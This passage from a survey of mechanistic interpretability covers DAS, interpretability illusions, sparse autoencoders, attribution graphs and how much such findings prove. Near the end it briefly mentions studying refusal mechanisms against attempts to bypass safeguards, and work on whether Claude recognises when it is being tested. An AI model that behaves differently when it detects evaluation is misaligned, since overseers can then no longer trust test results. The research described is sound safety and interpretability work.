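where b is the base's hidden state, s is the source's, and a is a vector of length one. Take b = (1, 2), s = (5, 7) and a = (1, 0). The difference s − b is (4, 5), its component along a is 4, and the result is (1, 2) + 4 × (1, 0) = (5, 2). The first number now comes from the source and the second is unchanged. With a slanted direction such as a = (0.6, 0.8), the same formula gives (4.84, 7.12). Both numbers change, but the part of the hidden state perpendicular to a remains as it was.

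To find the direction a, the researcher first states what the model should output after each swap if the hypothesis is true. Gradient descent then adjusts a, with the model's weights frozen, to make the swaps produce those outputs as often as possible. The more general method rotates the hidden state, replaces several of its coordinates and rotates it back. Researchers measure the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps on test examples that produce the predicted output.

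### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Researchers predict the effects of interventions using a simple algorithm that they suspect the network follows. Under causal abstraction, the algorithm correctly describes the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The algorithm stores p and q as separate variables and answers "true" if both are true. The network takes 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two hidden units:

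h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose h₁ stores p, the base is "false, true" and the source is "true, true". Copying the source's p into the algorithm makes both variables true, so it answers "true". In the network, the swap combines the source's h₁, 0.60, with the base's h₂, 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false". The network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, but the match fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes p and q in both units. If the researcher rotates the hidden state back before swapping, one coordinate equals p, the other equals q, and every swap gives the predicted answer. DAS learns rotations like this one.

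For a larger network trained to decide whether w = x has the same truth value as y = z, DAS scored 100% when testing for an algorithm that first computes the two equalities. It also scored 100% on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, when testing for a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues could split this implication variable into representations of the two separate words, so the model did not store the implication as such, despite the perfect score. They could not split the equality variables in this way.

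In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used distributed alignment search (DAS) to trace the name-order signal in GPT-2. At the last token, a single direction scored about 11% in the hidden state before layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 69% in the hidden state after the layer. Directions learned on individual heads in the layer all scored 0%, so the heads seem to carry the signal jointly.

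### Later layers can compensate

A component can matter even if removing it changes little. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with seven billion parameters and factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured a layer's importance both by how much its output directly adds to the score of the most likely next token and by how far that score falls when activations from other prompts replace the output. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because the replacement can also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

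In one example, the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the correct answer than usual, and some feedforward networks that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it by less. This self-repair made up for only part of the loss, but it means that removing a component can change the output by less than the component contributes in a normal run. A large effect is still good evidence that the component matters on those inputs.

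Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the hidden state. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect. The correction grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output, so when a researcher strengthens that output, the next layer may cancel part of the change.

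### Replacements and metrics

The result of an intervention depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original activation. A vector of zeros is simple, but the component may never produce anything like it. Activations from other prompts are more realistic, but McGrath and colleagues found that the effects varied so much between prompts that they averaged the results over 15 prompts. The replacement also determines what the experiment tests. Patching "The Eiffel Tower is in" with an activation from "The Colosseum is in" mainly changes which landmark the sentence is about. An activation from an unrelated sentence may also remove the information that the next word should be a place.

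The choice of metric can matter just as much. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction inside the layer 8 feedforward network, which had no effect when they replaced all of it. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John" but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases.

Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the score difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2 was not close to a tie on these sentences. It favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of a typical score difference would reduce this to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three effects of this size would together change it. It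 makes sense to report both metrics, since one measures how much a patch shifts the scores and the other measures how often it changes the answer.

### When a patch creates its own effect

Makelov and colleagues argue that the feedforward direction produces an illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is

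y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ contains x but has no effect, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch switches on h₂ because h₁ differs between the two inputs, but h₂ is never on in a normal run. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that this direction stores the input.

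Something similar can easily happen in a feedforward network. Each feedforward network in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 intermediate units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the intermediate activations have no effect on later computation. When Makelov and colleagues removed the ineffective part of their learned direction, the patch's effect fell from 46.7% of the score difference to 13.5%. DAS found another direction in the hidden state after the layer. This direction passed the same kind of test, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

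Wu and colleagues reply that this test also rejects correct explanations. In the three-unit network, patching along h₃ from input 5 into input 1 gives the correct output, 5. But part of the h₃ direction is ineffective too, because changes in h₂ and h₃ can cancel out. Without that part, the patch gives only 1.8. By this standard, h₃ would count as an illusion even though it carries the input. They regard the supposed illusions as facts about how networks distribute information.

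The objection to the test seems right, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feedforward direction. Replacing the feedforward network's entire activation, which includes that direction, never changed the answer and moved the scores slightly the wrong way. The effect appeared only when the patch combined part of one activation with the rest of another. Both groups agree that this network carries little or no usable information about name order. A researcher who finds a promising direction should therefore also patch the whole component to check that the effect remains.

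### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally looks for information along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A researcher could first transform the hidden state with any reversible function, called an alignment map, then swap coordinates and transform the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can fit any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that some hidden state at each layer can produce every possible output.

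Roughly, a map that is complicated enough can contain a lookup table. The map identifies the input from the hidden state and assigns whatever values the algorithm needs. After the swap, it converts those values into a hidden state that gives the required output. The match then reflects the map more than the network. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes also assumes that no two inputs share a hidden state.

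Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences about two people like the one about Mary and John. When the map was a neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so restricting the map to linear functions reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

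The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the learned map failed on the test set. Kumon and Yanaka found that ordinary DAS can also overfit to the words it was trained on. Testing on new vocabulary is therefore a useful check, as is comparing the results with a randomised-network baseline.

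Neither check shows how complex a map should be. Using a linear map means assuming that models store information as linear directions, and researchers have found exceptions, so such a map may miss information that the model uses. A more flexible map may fit an algorithm that the model does not follow. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose and advise deciding case by case.

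## Sparse autoencoders: finding features without labels

Probes and DAS require a researcher to know what to look for, such as grammatical number, and to supply examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a small network, needs no such examples. It learns to express each of a model's hidden states as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents.

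### Why one neuron responds to several things

A neuron is a single number in a layer's activations, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, and each hidden state is a sum of a few of these directions.

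A hidden state of two numbers can represent three topics, for example coffee as (1, 0), tennis as (−0.5, 0.87) and Morocco as (−0.5, −0.87). The first number, which is one neuron's activation, changes for all three topics, and it can't distinguish tennis from Morocco. The two numbers together identify each topic. But if all three topics occur at once, their vectors add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme works only if few features are active at a time, which is plausible for text, since hardly any word concerns coffee, tennis and Morocco together.

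### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list z with one activation per feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the hidden state:

z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constants. The function σ sets most activations to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.

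In the two-number example, the three topic directions can serve as both the rows of E and the columns of D, with b and c set to zero. For the tennis state (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder computes −0.5 for coffee, 1 for tennis and −0.5 for Morocco. ReLU leaves (0, 1, 0), and the decoder returns the tennis direction, which is the original state.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

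The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps z sparse, and λ sets its strength. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a count provides no useful gradient, because it stays the same when an activation shrinks slightly. Penalising the size of the activations instead lets the SAE reduce the penalty by making them all tiny and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate. Researchers therefore usually fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty also pushes activations too low even when a feature is clearly present. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

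### One feature from activation to steering

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined ready-made SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has its own SAE with about 32,000 features, eight times the number of dimensions in a hidden state. Their main example is feature 9463 in layer 18.

Nobody can label so many features by hand, so a second language model does it. It reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. For feature 9463, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote "mentions of coffee and related terms". To score a description, researchers ask a language model to use it to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, then compare the predictions with the real activations.

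Ronge and his co-authors checked this label on a paragraph about a café. The feature was active on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "portafilter" or "crema", and it also responded to coffee in German and Japanese translations. The feature was more active on test sentences that were more relevant to coffee, in a set that ranged from quantum physics to cappuccino.

The label is based only on activations. To test whether the feature also affects what the model writes, researchers use steering, which raises or lowers the feature's activation while the model generates text. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With the feature turned up, it wrote "coffee. I usually drink my coffee black". When the researchers turned the feature down and asked about a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil, the answer changed from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural".

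### From features to attribution graphs

A circuit describes how features activate one another and lead to an output. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) built circuits from features in GPT-2 Small, including one for sentences like the ones about Mary and John. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) applied a related method to an 18-layer model.

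Their method uses transcoders. An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder takes the input of a feedforward network and predicts the network's output from a few active features. Replacing all the feedforward networks with transcoders gives a "replacement model". For each prompt, the researchers also fix the attention weights at their values in the original model. This makes each feature's direct effect on a later feature linear, so it is easy to calculate. An attribution graph shows these effects as links between input tokens, active features and possible output tokens. It also contains nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, which are known as error nodes in the software library *circuit-tracer*.

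Anthropic used such graphs to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It also used them to study how the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This intervention is better evidence of planning than the graph alone because it tests the original model.

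The graphs account for only part of what a model does. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an online summary of the paper, the largest replacement model agrees with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. In the graph for a single prompt, error nodes represent the difference between the two models, but nobody can interpret them.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs also don't show why attention picks out particular words. For "The keys to the cabinet", a graph could show a plural feature influencing the verb, but not why attention picked out "keys". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

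### Labels that do not fit

Many of the features that Ronge and his co-authors examined fit their labels less well than number 9463. Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they turned it down, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. A feature with a label about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was just as active on the exposure of a photograph, and one labelled as climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

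The labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. For each feature, the researchers chose ten terms specific to its label, such as "Urban roast bar" for café culture. The matching feature was the most active of the five on only two of the five lists.

These cases are hand-picked, and Ronge and his co-authors say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the error rate is unknown. The labelling is also partly at fault. A detector for "coff" is a clear feature with the wrong description. The label would mislead someone searching for coffee, but a reader who looked at the activating passages might well notice that some mention coffins.

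### High scores without learned features

A label can also be accurate without describing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by whether a language model could use them to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

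The random models often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell close to chance. The random models had kept one vector per word, which probably explains much of their success. A typical feature in a random model responded to a single word, such as "small" or "papers", which is easy to describe.

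Heap and his colleagues conclude that one can't infer from a high average score that the features reflect learned computation. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models, because features from the trained models covered a wider range of words in later layers, while those from random models did not.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Two others froze the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights entirely. These restricted SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model:

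| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs were still partly trained. Their unfrozen parts could learn, and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Even so, the differences are so small that these tests can't validate the features an SAE has found.

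The same researchers also built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the top-k type recovered 43%. All four found mainly the common features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct hidden states well even when most of the features it learns are wrong.

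### Features that change between training runs

If SAE features were the model's own units, a second SAE trained on the same data should find them again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

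By this measure, 52.2% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 9.8% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8% but no further. Unstable features were mostly rare and tied to spelling or punctuation. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

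The space that the unstable features spanned was much more reproducible than the features themselves. An artificial dataset with 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane suggests why. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A plane has no natural axes. A map, for example, can describe every location using north and east or using two diagonals. Several sets of features therefore fit the data equally well, which is a problem of identifiability. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features span a space with an effective size of about 60% of the hidden state's dimensions, so knowing that this space is reproducible does little to explain what any one feature means.

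Stability separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and his colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic labels could still score highly. In their main experiment, half of the features reappeared in nearly every run, which would not happen if ordinary features were little more than their random starting directions. This limits what one can conclude from Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs, though the comparison is loose because the two groups used different models and dictionary sizes.

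### SAE features against simple probes

Imperfect features could still be useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. They compared five standard kinds of classifier, which used the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, with SAE probes, which used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

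For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and tested it on separate data, as a practitioner would. When SAE probes were among the options, they were chosen for 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. They did not help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than a plain linear probe when some labels were wrong.

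They also tended to perform worse on unfamiliar text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 in French. The coffee feature worked in three languages, but evidently not all features transfer this well.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token. That figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a good way to use every token.

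### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept these results but argue in *Position* that they test SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In all 113 tasks, the researchers named the concept in advance. A probe on the hidden states should do well against an SAE there, because the SAE works from the same hidden states and loses some of their information. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for questions where the concept is unknown, such as what makes readers click on a headline. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, some as familiar as surprise, and the researcher checks which ones predict clicks.

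Barez and colleagues similarly describe SAEs as designed for exploratory discovery. They recommend probes or DAS for concepts that have already been identified.

Kantamneni and colleagues themselves used an SAE to discover errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as acceptable or not. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it often didn't match CoLA's labels. Many of the disputed sentences turned out to be ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. An ordinary linear probe could find such errors too, but the researchers tried it only after the SAE had led them to suspect the labels. The case supports Peng and colleagues' claim that SAEs are a source of useful ideas, but it doesn't show that other methods would have missed those ideas.

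The 2026 results on stability and random baselines are less damaging to this use, because a researcher can test each suggestion and discard the bad ones. But a concept missing from one SAE's dictionary may appear in another's, so its absence is poor evidence that the model lacks it. It is also unclear whether Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs would suggest equally good hypotheses, since none of the four tests in the table measures discovery.

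Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAE features are only one of several possible ways to decompose a model's activity. They treat mechanisms found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the outside world, which then need independent evidence. For the headline question, that evidence could come from an experiment that shows readers two versions of the same headline, one more surprising than the other. The result would be informative even if the model never used a "surprise" feature.

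## When a finding supports a claim about the model

An interpretability method can return a result even when there is nothing to find. For *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers gave a BERT model random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged each sentence's hidden states at every layer and looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative. The model had learned nothing, yet some directions in its hidden states correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

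### Chance findings and information from the words

The correlations come from testing many directions. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty unrelated directions will appear correlated by chance, so a researcher who tests 600 of them should expect about 30 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.00008. The researchers deliberately left out any such correction to repeat the salmon study's mistake, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant with one.

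The probe's accuracy probably has a different cause. As in Heap and colleagues' random models, each word still has its own vector, so a sentence's averaged hidden state keeps traces of the words in it. A probe can then learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. Correcting for the number of tests does not remove this effect, because the hidden states do contain the information, even though it comes from the text and not from anything the model learned.

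A randomised-network baseline takes this into account. The researchers apply the same method to B copies of the model, each with fresh random weights, and count how many copies, k, score at least as well as the trained model. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is below 0.05 only if at most four of them match or beat the trained model. Twenty copies are enough if none matches or beats it.

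The researchers ran this test on the trained BERT with 1,000 review sentences. Sentiment probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. These probes therefore can't separate what BERT learned about sentiment from what the words supply. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its later layers did compare better with the random copies than its early ones. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

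Which weights to randomise depends on the question. In another experiment, the researchers probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places, given their names. They kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, which fell to about 38% after they passed through the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the end of the model. Most of the location information the probe found in this model is therefore already present in its word vectors.

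### Four failure modes

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways a finding can fail to support a claim. One is estimation error, which includes the uncorrected correlations in the random BERT and any result that changes with the random seed or the dataset. Another is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. In Geiger and colleagues' "p and q" network, for example, any explanation that assigns p to a single hidden unit wrongly predicts the results of some swaps.

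A finding can also be accurate but measure something other than what the researcher claims. For example, Elazar and colleagues' probe could find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but that does not show that BERT relies on them.

The remaining failure is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More data of the same kind reduces estimation error but does not resolve this problem, which *Dead Salmons* treats as the deepest of the four.

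### Many explanations for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network so small that they could list its possible explanations. It has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

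They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. More than one algorithm can compute XOR. For example, "p or q, but not both" gives the same answers as "p without q, or q without p", but the intermediate steps differ. The researchers tested two such algorithms with interchange interventions. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its units.

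These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since a circuit with one idle connection added presumably counts as a new circuit. But the two algorithms are different accounts of how the network gets its answer, and the test gave no reason to prefer either. The implications for language models are unclear, because larger networks had more explanations, networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer, and a language model is both far larger and trained on far more varied tasks.

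A finding can be ambiguous for two reasons. The first is underspecification, in which the measurements are too weak to tell explanations apart, as when a researcher has only a probe's accuracy. Researchers can reduce this problem by considering only certain explanations, such as linear ones. The second is overdetermination, in which the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. In that case, researchers need more varied interventions.

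*Dead Salmons* illustrates overdetermination with a network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Both are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help a researcher choose between them. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both units. The right interventions are obvious in this example but hard to find in a language model, where later layers can compensate for a change. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, instead of picking one, until someone finds those interventions.

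Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar ambiguity in GPT-2, using sentences like the ones about Mary and John. They searched for a small subnetwork that could do the task by itself, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Both always preferred the right name. However, searching through more than 30,000 connections is a kind of training, so it might produce a subnetwork that can do the task in isolation even if the full model does the task another way.

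Circuits can also look different and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections, even when the search was repeated with equally common tokens. But connections that the search selected only for rare tokens also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Circuits for subject–verb agreement followed the same pattern. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, their tests detected the difference. Chen and colleagues may have found so little overlap because their search penalised it.

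How much a circuit reveals about a task also depends on the components it is made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and feedforward networks overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, so they reveal little about any one task. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples of it. Whether a circuit is unique may also depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were more common when the model was unsure of its answer.

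### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy. A claim at one level needs more than evidence from the level below. The paper's main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

A probe can test for association, which means whether certain activations go together with refusals. A good score supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the probed layer. Intervention methods such as patching or steering can show that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. They can't show that the researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the same change will work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Counterfactual claims concern a single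 case, such as whether the model would have refused a harmful prompt it complied with if a certain activation had been different.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching alone cannot answer counterfactual questions, because the researcher must also specify what would have stayed the same. This seems too strict for a single activation. The prompt and the weights determine the whole computation, apart from the random choice of tokens, so rerunning the prompt with that activation changed shows what would have happened. The difficulty does arise when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, a researcher needs a theory of which activations constitute the recognition.

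Papers often use stronger words than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. A reader could take the wording of 53.5% of the claims to imply a higher level than the method had reached. A typical example is a paper that describes a patching experiment as finding "the circuit" for a task. The estimate is rough because seven language models that graded the same claims agreed only moderately. Excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers it to 47%. The grading also ignored hedges such as "may encode", so it measures how a hasty reader could understand a claim, which may be stronger than the researchers meant.

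### Grading a claim about agreement

An intervention that changes a model's output still leaves much of the mechanism unexplained. Hu and colleagues divide the route from measurement to mechanism into smaller steps, with examples from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds immediately sing worse, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The immediate effect shows that the region matters but not what it does, because silencing it also disrupts other regions that receive its signals.

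Researchers may know what each part of a system does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Before a mouse moves, both halves of a region in its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. If researchers briefly silence one half, its activity soon recovers, but if they silence both, the activity does not recover in time. This suggests that either half can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

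Schiffman's experiments on subject–verb agreement can serve as a test case. Take the claim that a language model makes the verb agree by means of one direction that stores the subject's number:

| Step | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | Can a researcher read the subject's number from the hidden state? | Yes, one direction tracks it |
| Used | Does changing this information change the verb as predicted? | Yes, reversing the direction reverses the preference |
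| Causally relevant | Does the behaviour depend on this direction? | Yes, removing it ruins agreement |
| Role known | What exactly does the direction do? | Partly |
| Organisation known | How do the parts of the model produce agreement together? | No |

The role is only partly known. Removing this direction lowered the score to 0.25 or less, but if the hidden state held the subject's number only there, the score would have fallen to about 0.5, the level of guessing. Something else in the hidden state therefore seems to favour the wrong verb. The organisation is unknown because the experiments did not show how the models pick out the subject. The evidence reaches the level of intervention in Pearl's hierarchy. It also supports a counterfactual claim for one prompt, "The key next to the cabinets", because Schiffman reran that prompt with the direction reversed.

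Schiffman found such a direction in all six models he tested, but a claim about language models in general also covers models that nobody has examined. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that mechanisms in two models can be alike in some ways and not others. They may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in similar layers, connect to similar components or have similar weights. He tracked attention heads that attend to the preceding token in Pythia models of four sizes, using nine random seeds per size. These heads emerged after roughly two billion tokens of training in every model, but their positions varied much more. A claim about when a mechanism develops may therefore extend to a new model even if a claim about its location does not.

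### One true mechanism or a useful model

How many of these steps a researcher needs to complete depends on their aim. Realists want to find the mechanism the network actually has. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanism people can uncover and understand. Pragmatists want an account that lets them predict and control the network, and they don't mind if another would do equally well.

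Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells, and none of these levels is more real than the others. Similarly, SAEs with different settings divide a model's activity into coarser or finer features, and which division is better may depend on its purpose. This argument is convincing for explanations at different levels of detail, but it doesn't account for Méloux and colleagues' result, because they kept the purpose and the kind of explanation fixed and still found competing explanations.

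A better argument for pragmatism is that researchers can measure usefulness. Nobody can look up a network's true mechanism, and indirect signs of having found it have proved unreliable. Heap and colleagues' random models, for example, often scored about as well on feature labels as trained ones. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work whose progress it can measure on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes when it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. And if two explanations always lead to the same predictions and interventions, choosing between them makes no practical difference. Méloux and colleagues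 mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different things but predict the same results.

The best argument for realism is that two explanations can agree on every prompt in an experiment and disagree on one that nobody has tested. Joshi and colleagues, who are not strict realists, use this point against pure pragmatism. Success on a proxy task is a reason for confidence elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail at the real goal. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature was nearly perfect in English and much worse in French. Someone who knew exactly what the feature responded to could have predicted the drop.

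Realists and pragmatists both have to rule out rival explanations, but pragmatists have fewer to rule out. An engineer who wants to make a model refuse more often only has to rule out explanations that would change the intervention. A linguist who wants to know whether a model computes agreement the way speakers do also has to rule out explanations that predict the same verbs through a different computation.

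## What model internals can show about human grammar

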